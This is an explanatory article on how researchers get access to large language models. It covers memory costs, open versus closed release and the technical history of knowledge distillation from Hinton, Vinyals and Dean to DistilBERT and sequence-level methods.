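# Access to large AI models through knowledge distillation and open-source communities

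## Why are large models out of reach for many researchers?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues by assigning a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. To generate text, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Few organisations can afford to build and operate the largest models, and several of those that can keep their models private. Researchers elsewhere have two main ways of getting closer to these models. They can use knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, or they can draw on the work of open communities, chiefly EleutherAI, a research collective that trains and publishes its own models, and Hugging Face, a company whose website stores models that anyone can download.

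A model's parameters, also called weights, are a very long list of numbers that store what it has learned. During training, the developer feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the token that follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely, repeating this across an enormous body of text. Running the model, called inference, uses the parameters without changing them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its internals, and train it further on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning.

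Four separate things can stop a researcher who wants to study a large model:

- They may lack the machines to train a model of that size.
- They may lack the machines to run one that somebody else has trained.
- The owner may refuse to hand over the weights.
- The owner may publish the weights and keep the training data secret, so that nobody outside can check whether a correct answer came from reasoning or from a memorised page.

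Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's website or programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) classed Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as open-weight, and EleutherAI's Pythia and the OLMo models, which Lambert helped build, as fully open (Lambert's term is "open source"). Some models fall in between. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

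### How much memory a model takes

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run nearly all large models, work fast only on numbers held in their own memory. So it matters a great deal whether the parameters fit. The estimate, as Raschka gives it in a guide to running models on limited hardware, is one multiplication:

memory for the weights ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter takes 4 bytes when stored at 32 bits and 2 bytes at 16 bits, the usual format. At 16 bits, a model therefore needs 2 GB of memory for every billion parameters, the rule of thumb in Hugging Face's *Optimizing LLMs for Speed and Memory*. For OctoCoder, a code-writing model with about 15.5 billion parameters, the rule predicts 31 GB, and Hugging Face measured a peak of 29 GB. The figures differ only because the measuring script counted a gigabyte as 1,024³ bytes instead of a billion.

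GPT-3, the model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters:

175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 GB

The largest open release of 2026 up to July, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 2.78 trillion:

2.78 trillion × 2 bytes ≈ 5.6 TB

An Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that costs roughly $25,000, has 80 GB of memory. Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU has up to 288 GB, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*. GPT-3 stored at 16 bits per parameter would need five H100s or two Rubins, and Kimi K3 would need 70 H100s or 20 Rubins.

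The 5.6 TB figure for Kimi K3 is a 16-bit equivalent. Moonshot trained the model to work with weights of about 4 bits each, and the published files come to 1.56 TB, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Six Rubins could hold these files, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on a linked system of 64 or more accelerators. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, meaning that it consists largely of 896 sub-networks, of which only 16 work on any given token. About 104 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, which greatly reduces the arithmetic, but all the sub-networks must still be stored because the next token may use a different 16.

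Running a model also takes memory beyond its weights. As the model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so far, and this cache grows with the length of the text. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights need 810 GB, and the cache for a text of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens, adds 123 GB. Holding both takes twelve H100 GPUs, which cost about $300,000, not counting servers or electricity.

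Training needs far more. NAIRR, a US programme that gives researchers computing time, advises applicants in NAIRR's *GPU Estimate* to plan for about 40 GB per billion parameters, against the 2 GB that the weights take up when the model merely runs. For each billion parameters, the training software has to keep:

- two copies of the weights at different precision (6 GB);
- the gradients, which record the direction in which to nudge each parameter (2 GB);
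- running averages that set the size of each nudge (8 GB);
- intermediate results from the text it is currently processing (20 to 24 GB).

A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, has 14 GB of weights and needs about 280 GB of memory to train. This estimate assumes 40 GB per billion parameters, a deliberately cautious ceiling. Solaiman and colleagues cite 3.25 TB for fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, or about 8 GB per billion. Even at that lower rate, training a model the size of GPT-3 would take 1.4 TB, and the machines would also have to process the whole training text. Companies have most of the computing power at this scale, and universities' share of the largest models has fallen.

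### How release narrowed

Devlin and Chang (2018) announced in *Open Sourcing BERT* that Google was publishing the code and trained weights of BERT, a model that learned to fill in missing words. Google had already paid for the training, so researchers could skip that cost. Anyone could fine-tune BERT into a strong question-answering system in a few hours on one GPU. Devlin and Chang expected that most researchers who used BERT would never need to train such a model from scratch.

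OpenAI departed from this practice in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI withheld the model's weights, dataset and training code, saying it worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a version with 117 million parameters, and in May one with 345 million, while sharing the larger versions with partners in AI and security research. It released the full model nine months after the first announcement, with the stated aim of helping people build detectors for GPT-2's output.

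The delay in releasing GPT-2 had nothing to do with hardware, since by the memory rule the model takes about 3 GB at 16 bits. OpenAI also acknowledged that some outside researchers could reproduce the model, so the delay only gave time for study and discussion.

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3. Instead, from June 2020 it sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's machines and get text back. OpenAI explained that the revenue would pay for its research, and that models this large were too expensive for anyone but larger companies to run. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes the company as also wanting to be able to cut off abusers, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. The cost argument is partly fair, since most university groups in 2020 could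 not have used 350 GB of weights, and OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API by September of that year. But cost is no reason to refuse the weights to the groups that did have the machines, and for them the API was a poor substitute because it originally allowed only queries.

The leading models of late 2026 are closed, as GPT-3 was. Lambert pointed out in October that these include Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models. OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models closed but publish the weights of other families, gpt-oss and Gemma. The top open-weight models have grown very large since 2020, and most are now Chinese. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it described the model as still behind the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but ahead of the others it tested. NVIDIA's model catalogue (2026)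 lists the size, collection and labelling of Kimi K3's training data as undisclosed.

### From released to usable

The terms "open" and "closed" are too coarse for this history. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces them with six levels of release. Irene Solaiman, of Hugging Face, based the levels on systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and placed each system by how its developer first released it.

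- **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher is an example.
- **Gradual or staged.** The developer publishes in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- **Hosted.** People use the model through a website or app that the developer runs, as with ChatGPT.
- **API.** Outside software can query the model and sometimes fine-tune it. GPT-3 belongs here.
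- **Downloadable.** The weights are available, but the developer holds back other components, such as the training data.
- **Fully open.** Everything is available, as with EleutherAI's GPT-J and with BLOOM, which a community of more than 1,000 researchers called BigScience built in public.

Each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier and misuse harder to control. Developers can also restrict any of the middle levels to approved users, but this doesn't always prevent leaks. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access. Solaiman also charted releases over time and found that they became more closed after GPT-2. Models with fewer than about six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be more closed. The chart ends in 2022, before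 Meta's first LLaMA model began the current run of large open-weight releases, so this link between size and openness no longer holds.

The gradient ranks what an owner offers, not what a given person can do with it. Solaiman noted in 2023 that a model's size limits who can run it, even if anyone can download it, and the 2025 paper by Solaiman and colleagues builds on this by separating release from access. It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (software and interfaces) and utility (qualities such as the languages a model handles). For example, anyone may download DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, but running it as its makers recommend takes eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, at a cost of about $256,000. Through an API, the same model cost $1.10 per million output tokens in early 2025, compared with $30 for the closed GPT-4. An open-weight model hosted by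 someone else can therefore be the cheapest option for a group that can't afford the hardware to run it.

Download counts are consistent with this. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports figures from Hugging Face's summer 2026 survey of the models on its site. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. The all-time count favours small models because they have been around for longer, but even in 2026, models above 70 billion parameters made up only 3% of downloads. The figures understate the use of large models, since people can query a model on another company's servers without downloading it.

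The size of training data is a similar problem. The non-profit institute Ai2 (2026), which makes the OLMo models, publishes the data, the data mixes and the checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) as well as the final weights. It has an agreement with Hugging Face for nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of storage to keep these files available. A researcher can have the legal right to download every file but lack the space to store them.

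Four kinds of work lower these barriers, and each helps with some barriers more than others. Distillation produces a smaller model. Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, so the weights take a quarter of the space at 4 bits that they take at 16. With hosting, another organisation stores the model, or runs it and answers queries. In open training, a group pays to train a model and publishes everything.

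| | Training a large model | Running it | Obtaining its weights | Seeing its training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distillation** | Partly: training the small model costs far less, but yields only some of the large one's abilities | Yes, for the small model; versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 run on a personal computer | Only the small model's weights | No |
| **Quantization** | Little | Yes: a half or a quarter of the memory | No; someone must have the weights already | No |
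| **Hosting** | Little; some hosts offer fine-tuning | Yes, on someone else's machines, usually for a fee | Only if the owner has released them | Only if the owner has released them |
| **Open training** | Yes, in that one group pays and the rest reuse the result | No, unless the group also publishes small versions | Yes | Yes |

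## How did Hinton, Vinyals and Dean move knowledge from a large network to a small one?

Distillation is older than large language models, and its inventors wanted models that take less computing power to run. In 2006, Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published a way to compress ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble is usually more accurate than any of its members because they make different mistakes, but every member has to run on every input. The 2006 method runs the ensemble over a large collection of unlabelled data, records its predictions, and trains one neural network to reproduce them. Ba and Caruana report in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that these networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. According to a passage quoted in FastML's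 *Geoff Hinton's Dark Knowledge*, Caruana wanted models that would fit on "a PDA, hearing aid, or satellite".

Much of the difficulty lay in finding data, because the small network has to learn how the ensemble behaves on realistic inputs, and there may not be enough of those. Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, describes a 2006 procedure called MUNGE that makes new examples by combining and altering real ones. In Papamakarios's own tests, a small network trained on an ensemble's outputs for real images of digits classified 97.5% of test images correctly, compared with 92.0% when the outputs were for random noise.

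Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, took up the idea at Google and called it distillation. They wanted to make models cheap to deploy to many users. Training can use enormous computation because nobody is waiting for an answer, but a live service has to reply quickly and cheaply. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* quotes Vinyals as saying that running an ensemble was "incredibly cumbersome and expensive". They were not trying to widen research access. The paper's largest distillation experiment used a version of the speech model in Android voice search, so any savings would go to Google and its customers.

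### Why wrong answers carry information

A classifier normally trains on hard labels, which give the correct class a 1 and every other class a 0. Vinyals objected, according to Quanta Magazine, that this penalises confusing a dog with a fox as heavily as confusing a dog with a pizza. A trained network, however, gives every class some probability, and the small probabilities differ from one another in useful ways. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network shown a picture of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". The network picks up this resemblance while learning to identify the correct class, without any labels for how similar the classes are.

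Distillation trains the small network, called the student, on all of the probabilities produced by the large network or ensemble, called the teacher. Hinton and colleagues call these probabilities soft targets. In *Dark knowledge*, a set of slides on the same work, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean point out that a hard label can supply at most log N bits of information when there are N classes. For the ten digits, that is about 3.3 bits per image, while a soft target gives a probability for each digit.

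The trouble is that a good teacher is usually very confident. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another 2 might get the reverse. The pattern records which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. But the usual training loss, cross-entropy, weights each class by its target probability:

C = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the target probability for class i and qᵢ is the student's. A class with a target probability of one in a million contributes almost nothing to the sum, so a student trained on these raw probabilities learns little more than it would from hard labels.

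### Raising the temperature

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with a function called the softmax. Hinton and colleagues divide the logits by a number T, the temperature, before that conversion:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In this formula, zᵢ is the logit for class i. Networks normally use T = 1, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly across the classes. Suppose the teacher's logits for the BMW picture are 10 for "BMW", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot".

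| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| T = 5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| T = 20 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

At T = 1 the truck is about 55 times as probable as the carrot, but both probabilities are too small to affect training much. At T = 5 the ratio is about 2.2, and both are large enough to matter. Raising T further flattens the distribution until the classes are hard to tell apart. A good temperature lies between these extremes and may differ between examples. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) found that with one fixed temperature, the softness of the targets varies widely between examples, with many outliers.

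### The two-part loss

The student trains on a "transfer set", which can be unlabelled data or the teacher's original training set. Where the correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues combine two cross-entropies:

loss = T² × C(teacher at T, student at T) + w × C(correct label, student at 1)

The soft-target term compares the student's predictions with the teacher's, using the same high temperature for both. The hard-label term compares the student's predictions at temperature T = 1 with the correct answer. Its weight w usually works best when it is considerably lower than the weight on the soft-target term. The hard-label term helps because a small student typically cannot match the teacher exactly, and it is better for the remaining error to lean towards the correct answer. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

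The factor T² needs explaining, and the explanation also shows how distillation relates to older methods. Write vᵢ for the teacher's logits and pᵢ for its softened probabilities. Differentiating the soft-target cross-entropy, before the T² is applied, with respect to one of the student's logits gives

∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T

If T is large compared with the logits, exp(x) is close to 1 + x, and the softmax becomes approximately

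qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T)

with the same form for pᵢ, using vᵢ. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can shift each set of logits to have a mean of zero. The sums in the denominators then vanish, and

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

Apart from the constant 1/(N T²), this is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)². So at high temperatures, distillation amounts to pushing each student logit towards the corresponding teacher logit.

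The soft-target gradient shrinks as 1/T². One factor of 1/T arises because dividing a logit by T weakens the effect of any change to it, and the other because the softened probabilities of teacher and student draw closer together as T rises. Multiplying the soft-target loss by T² cancels both factors, so an experimenter can change the temperature without the hard-label term dominating training.

The BMW example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a student identifies the BMW but ranks the other two classes in the wrong order, with logits of 10, 0 and 4 where the teacher has 10, 4 and 0. Training should raise the student's truck logit, and the gradient measures how strongly it does so.

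| Temperature | Size of the gradient on the truck logit | Multiplied by T² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.0029 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.00013 | 1.30 |

At T = 1 the student's mistake produces only a very small gradient. At T = 5 the gradient is about ten times larger, but by T = 20 it is almost as small as at T = 1 and is useful only when multiplied by T². The last column approaches 4/3, the value the approximation predicts (a logit difference of 4 divided by three classes). Multiplying by T² is only a rough correction at low temperatures, but it remains the convention, according to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026).

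### Is it better to match logits directly?

Hinton and colleagues credit Caruana's group with training students on the logits by minimising the squared difference. Papamakarios dates that technique to Ba and Caruana's 2014 paper and describes the 2006 method as labelling data with the ensemble. The derivation makes logit matching a special case of distillation, except for the small difference that distillation ignores any constant added to all the logits. It does so at every temperature, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Ba and Caruana note that the logits 10, 20, 30 and −10, 0, 10 therefore produce identical probabilities, and they want the student to learn which set the teacher had.

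Ba and Caruana found that regression on logits beat the other losses they tried, including one that matched the teacher's ordinary probabilities. Hinton and colleagues argue that a moderate temperature may do better still, because it largely ignores very negative logits. The teacher's training hardly constrains those logits, so they could be mostly noise, but they could also hold useful knowledge. Hinton and colleagues treat the choice as a question for experiment, and their results suggest that the best temperature depends on the student's size. Students with 300 or more units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. A very small student can't hold everything the teacher knows, and it seems to do better when it ignores the very negative logits. The drawback, as Papamakarios points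 out, is that the temperature is another setting to tune.

### The digit experiments

Hinton and colleagues first tested distillation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained the large network with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and shifted the images by up to two pixels so that the network would learn to recognize digits in slightly different positions. They trained the small network without dropout or shifted images.

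| Network | Units in each of two hidden layers | Test errors out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | 1,200 | 67 |
| Small network, labels only | 800 | 146 |
| Small network, distilled at T = 20 | 800 | 74 |

Distillation closed about 91% of the gap between the two networks. Although the student trained on no shifted images, it also benefited from the teacher's training on them, because the teacher's soft targets reflected that training.

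The result is less dramatic than it looks, both because the student has about 1.3 million parameters, a little over half its teacher's 2.4 million, and because the paper gives no result for a small network trained on labels with dropout and shifted images. That would be a fairer comparison than the small network that made 146 errors. Papamakarios tried a much harsher compression, from an ensemble of 30 networks with about 16 million parameters in total to a student with about 41,000, roughly 400 times fewer. The ensemble scored 98.67%, the student 97.46%, and an identical small network trained on the labels 97.14%. Distillation closed only about a fifth of the gap between the small network and the ensemble, and the gain was within the margin of error. Papamakarios did not raise the temperature, however, so this does not test the full 2015 method.

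Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The distilled student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it still recognised 87% of a digit it had never met in training. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when looking at other digits. Most of the errors occurred because the student's bias for "3", a constant added to that class's logit, was much too low, as no training image had been a 3. Raising the bias by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, with only 14 on threes (98.6% correct), though errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. When the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, the student got 47.3% of the test images wrong, and 13.2% after a similar correction.

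The corrected results overstate what a user could achieve, because Hinton and colleagues chose the size of each adjustment using test performance. Even so, the uncorrected accuracy of 87% is hard to explain unless the soft targets carry a lot of information about classes missing from the data.

### The speech experiment

The larger test used a speech recogniser with eight hidden layers and about 85 million parameters. The network classified each 10-millisecond frame of audio as one of 14,000 states, which correspond to fragments of speech sounds. Other software then assembled these into words. Hinton and colleagues trained the network on about 2,000 hours of spoken English. They then trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting points, averaged their predictions, and distilled that ensemble into a single network.

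| System | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled single network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled network kept 1.9 of the ensemble's 2.2 points of improvement in frame accuracy, and all of its improvement in word error rate, with a tenth of the computation needed to run the ensemble. The improvement in word error rate was only 0.2 points, or about 46 words on the 23,000-word test set.

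The student here was the same size as each member of the ensemble. The experiment therefore shows that one network can learn most of what ten have learned, but it gives little evidence about shrinking a single large network. The paper mentions a speech study by Li, Zhao, Huang and Gong that tried this with a temperature of 1 and unlabelled data, but their best student closed only 28% of the gap between the small and the large network.

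Another result from the speech work matters more to people with few resources. Hinton and colleagues trained the 85-million-parameter network on only 3% of the data, about 20 million examples. With hard labels, its test accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then fell sharply as it began to memorise the examples. With soft targets from a network trained on all the data, it settled at 57.0%, compared with 58.9% when trained on the full data set. The total cost of training was no lower, since the teacher had already been trained on all the data, but the student cost less to train.

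### When is copying cheaper than learning?

That saving raises a more general question, which Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, tries to answer mathematically. The starting point is PAC-learning ("probably approximately correct"), a framework from 1984. A learner receives random inputs with their correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a model that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. In Boix-Adserà's version, PAC-distillation, the algorithm also receives the trained teacher f, for example as a file of weights, and the error of a student g is its rate of disagreement with the teacher:

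error(g) = probability that g(x) ≠ f(x), for a random input x

Distilling can't be harder than learning in this framework, because an algorithm that has the teacher can always use it to label the inputs and then learn in the ordinary way. The main theorem shows that it can be far easier. Suppose the family of possible students contains models that match the teacher as closely as anyone likes, and the possible inputs can be listed one by one (the list may be infinite). Then the number of random inputs needed is at most

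n = ln(1/δ) / ε, rounded up

For 99% agreement with 95% confidence, n is 300, regardless of the teacher's size. The proof picks a student that agrees with the teacher on a finite portion of the list containing all the sampled inputs. The student can fall short of 99% agreement only if more than 1% of the probability lies outside that portion and none of the 300 samples fell there, which happens less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

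The assumption about the student family matters most. A student with a small, fixed number of parameters generally cannot match a much larger teacher perfectly, so the sensible aim is to find the best student in the family. Boix-Adserà proves that for some families this takes a number of samples that grows with the number of possible inputs, and an earlier result shows that for others no finite number is enough.

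The theorem also addresses only the number of samples needed and gives no fast way to find the student. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) shows that the training method can make a large difference. It studies networks that learn a parity function, which indicates whether an odd or even number of certain hidden inputs are switched on. The paper proves a lower bound on the number of examples needed to distil in one go, then gives a more efficient scheme that first trains part of the student on the teacher's early layers.

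In Boix-Adserà's results, the computing time needed to copy a network depends on the copier's access to it. Learning a function that depends on only k of its d inputs from noisy examples probably takes on the order of dᵏ operations, or 10 billion for 5 relevant inputs out of 100. Someone who can query a network that has already learned the function can recover it far faster, without seeing the weights. For decision trees, which classify by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, queries alone are not enough in general. Boix-Adserà's fast algorithm reads the network's internal activations, and it works only if each step of the tree's reasoning is a simple weighted sum of them. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that nobody has ruled out a faster learner, so the speed advantage over learning from examples is also conjectural.

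Boix-Adserà concludes that a large institution could train a model on a huge amount of data and smaller groups could then distil it with far fewer resources, a conclusion the 2015 paper did not draw. But Boix-Adserà expects that distilling language models will need new ideas, partly because they memorise a great deal of information that a small, simple model has no room for.

### What the 2015 results leave open about language models

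Hinton and colleagues tested classifiers, which make one choice from a fixed list for each input. A language model builds on its own earlier choices, so a student can drift away from the kind of text it trained on, a problem the 2015 experiments could not have revealed. The researchers also measured performance by counting correct answers, which does not show whether a student makes the same mistakes as its teacher.

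The paper also involved far less compression than distilling Kimi K3 into a 7-billion-parameter student, which would be about 400 times smaller than its teacher. The digit student was about half its teacher's size, and the speech student was the same size as one ensemble member. Hinton and colleagues did not distil their biggest system, an image classifier for 15,000 categories that Google had trained for about six months. They improved its accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1% by adding 61 specialist networks, but said they had not yet shown that they could distil the specialists back into one network. In 2019, researchers tested distillation on language models with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

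The 2015 method needs the teacher's probabilities for every class, or the logits used to compute them. Hinton and colleagues had these because they were using their own models as teachers. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can compute them too, but the owner of a closed model can withhold them and return only text.

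## How are language models distilled when the teacher can be opened?

A language model is in effect a classifier that chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so a student can learn from a teacher's soft targets much as the digit classifiers of 2015 did. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of predicting the missing last word of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful". BERT assigns the highest probabilities to "day" and "life", but it also assigns some to "future", "story" and "world".

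Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote down the obvious extension of the 2015 loss while trying to shrink translation systems. It adds up the cross-entropy over every position j in the sentence and every token k in the vocabulary:

loss = −Σⱼ Σₖ p(k | words before j) × log q(k | words before j)

Here p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The words before j come from the training data, so both models always receive correct text as input. Kim and Rush call this word-level distillation.

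### DistilBERT, 2019

Sanh and colleagues, at Hugging Face, used the word-level idea to shrink BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. They cut its layers from twelve to six and dropped two small components. They kept the remaining layers the same width, because narrowing them to reach the same number of parameters would have saved less time. Before training, they copied every other layer of BERT into the student instead of starting it from random numbers.

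The training loss had three terms:

- a soft-target term, which compared the student's probabilities for the hidden word with BERT's at a raised temperature;
- the ordinary term, which compared them with the word that was really there;
- a cosine term, which pushed the student's hidden states (the vectors a network computes internally for each token) to point in the same direction as BERT's.

| | BERT | DistilBERT |
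|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 66 million |
| Time to process one test set on a CPU | 668 s | 410 s |
| Average over GLUE, a set of nine English tests | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb), accuracy | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), F1 score | 88.5 | 85.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), accuracy | 69.3 | 59.9 |

DistilBERT's average score is 77.0 and BERT's is 79.5, so DistilBERT is usually described as keeping 97% of BERT's performance. The loss is uneven across tasks. On RTE, which has two possible answers, guessing scores about 50%, and DistilBERT lost roughly half of BERT's lead over guessing.

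Sanh and colleagues also removed the ingredients one at a time. The student's GLUE score fell by 3.69 points when it started from random weights instead of the teacher's layers, by 2.96 without the soft targets, by 1.46 without the cosine term, and by only 0.31 without the ordinary training term. Copying the teacher's layers and matching its hidden states therefore improved the student substantially. Both require access to the inside of the teacher, so someone with only BERT's probabilities could not have built the same student.

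Training DistilBERT took eight GPUs about 90 hours, or about 720 GPU-hours. Sanh and colleagues contrast this with RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT, which took 1,024 larger GPUs a day. The comparison slightly understates the compute distillation needs, since it leaves out the training of BERT, the teacher.

DistilBERT is still used as a lightweight text classifier. For example, *Annotate Rhetorical Relations with INCEpTION* (2025) fine-tuned both DistilBERT and BERT to label how parts of a text relate to each other. But DistilBERT predicts missing words and does not generate text, and distillation research has moved to generative models. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) groups DistilBERT with traditional methods, in which the student learns from a fixed set of teacher targets. It describes on-policy methods as the response to the weaknesses of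 this approach.

DistilBERT's method of building a student from its teacher has lasted better. According to Multiverse Computing's *Making Knowledge Distillation Cheap Enough to Run at Scale* (2026), it has become standard practice to compress a large open model and then distil the original into the compressed version to recover what it lost. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Puzzle 75B and Multiverse's own Hypernova 60B are recent examples.

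### Learning from whole sentences

Word-level distillation teaches the student one decision at a time, always after correct words, so it does little to prepare a translation system for continuing from its own mistakes. Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for complete sentences. Nobody can compute that loss directly, because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length, so they replaced the whole distribution with the teacher's single best sentence:

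1. Train a teacher.
2. Run it over the training set and keep its best translation of each sentence.
3. Train the student on those translations in the ordinary way, as if people had written them.

To find the best translation, they used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial sentences at each step (five, in this case), while greedy decoding just picks the most likely next word. Their main test used four million English–German sentence pairs. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better), and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the human translation (lower is better).

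| Model | Parameters | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 221 million | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Student, no distillation | 84 million | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Student, word-level | 84 million | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 |
| Student, sequence-level | 84 million | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 |

The sequence-level student nearly matches the teacher even with greedy decoding, which lets it translate 1,051 words a second on a GPU, compared with 102 for the teacher with beam search. It also translates better than the undistilled student, but it predicts human translations less well, with a perplexity almost three times as high.

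Kim and Rush attribute both results to the student concentrating its probability on fewer translations. On average, the sequence-level student puts 16.9% of its probability on a single translation of each sentence, compared with 0.9% for the undistilled student. A small network can't model every acceptable translation, and this one uses its capacity on those close to the teacher's top-scoring translation. The sequence-level method didn't always beat word-level training. On a much smaller Thai–English data set, the two did about equally well, and combining them did better than either.

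Sequence-level distillation works without the teacher's probabilities because the student in step 3 is trained only on text. It is the forerunner of the output-only methods used to train Alpaca and the small DeepSeek-R1 models.

### Spreading out or concentrating

The choice between covering everything and concentrating on the best answers also depends on how the loss measures the distance between teacher and student. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and comes in two directions:

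forward KL = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

reverse KL = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

Forward KL equals the cross-entropy of the 2015 method (at a temperature of 1) minus a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so minimising one minimises the other. Forward KL weights each answer by how likely the teacher is to give it, while reverse KL weights it by how likely the student is to give it.

Suppose a prompt asks the model to call a coin toss. The teacher splits nearly all its probability between "heads" and "tails", but the student is too simple to copy that pattern. It can either spread its probability evenly or concentrate it on one answer.

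| | heads | tails | spoon | seven | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | | |
| Student that spreads | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.60** | 1.27 |
| Student that concentrates | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | **0.62** |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability. The student that concentrates gives tails a probability of 0.01, compared with the teacher's 0.49, which adds 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01) = 1.91 to its score. Reverse KL is lower for the student that concentrates. The spreading student gives "spoon" a probability of 0.25, compared with the teacher's 0.01, which adds 0.25 × log(0.25/0.01) = 0.80 to its score, and "seven" adds the same again. The concentrating student's low probability for tails barely changes its reverse KL, because that probability multiplies the term.

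*MiniLLM* (2023) argues that forward KL makes a small model put probability on text the teacher would almost never produce, which leads to low-quality output. It therefore trains with reverse KL to keep the student near the teacher's main answers.

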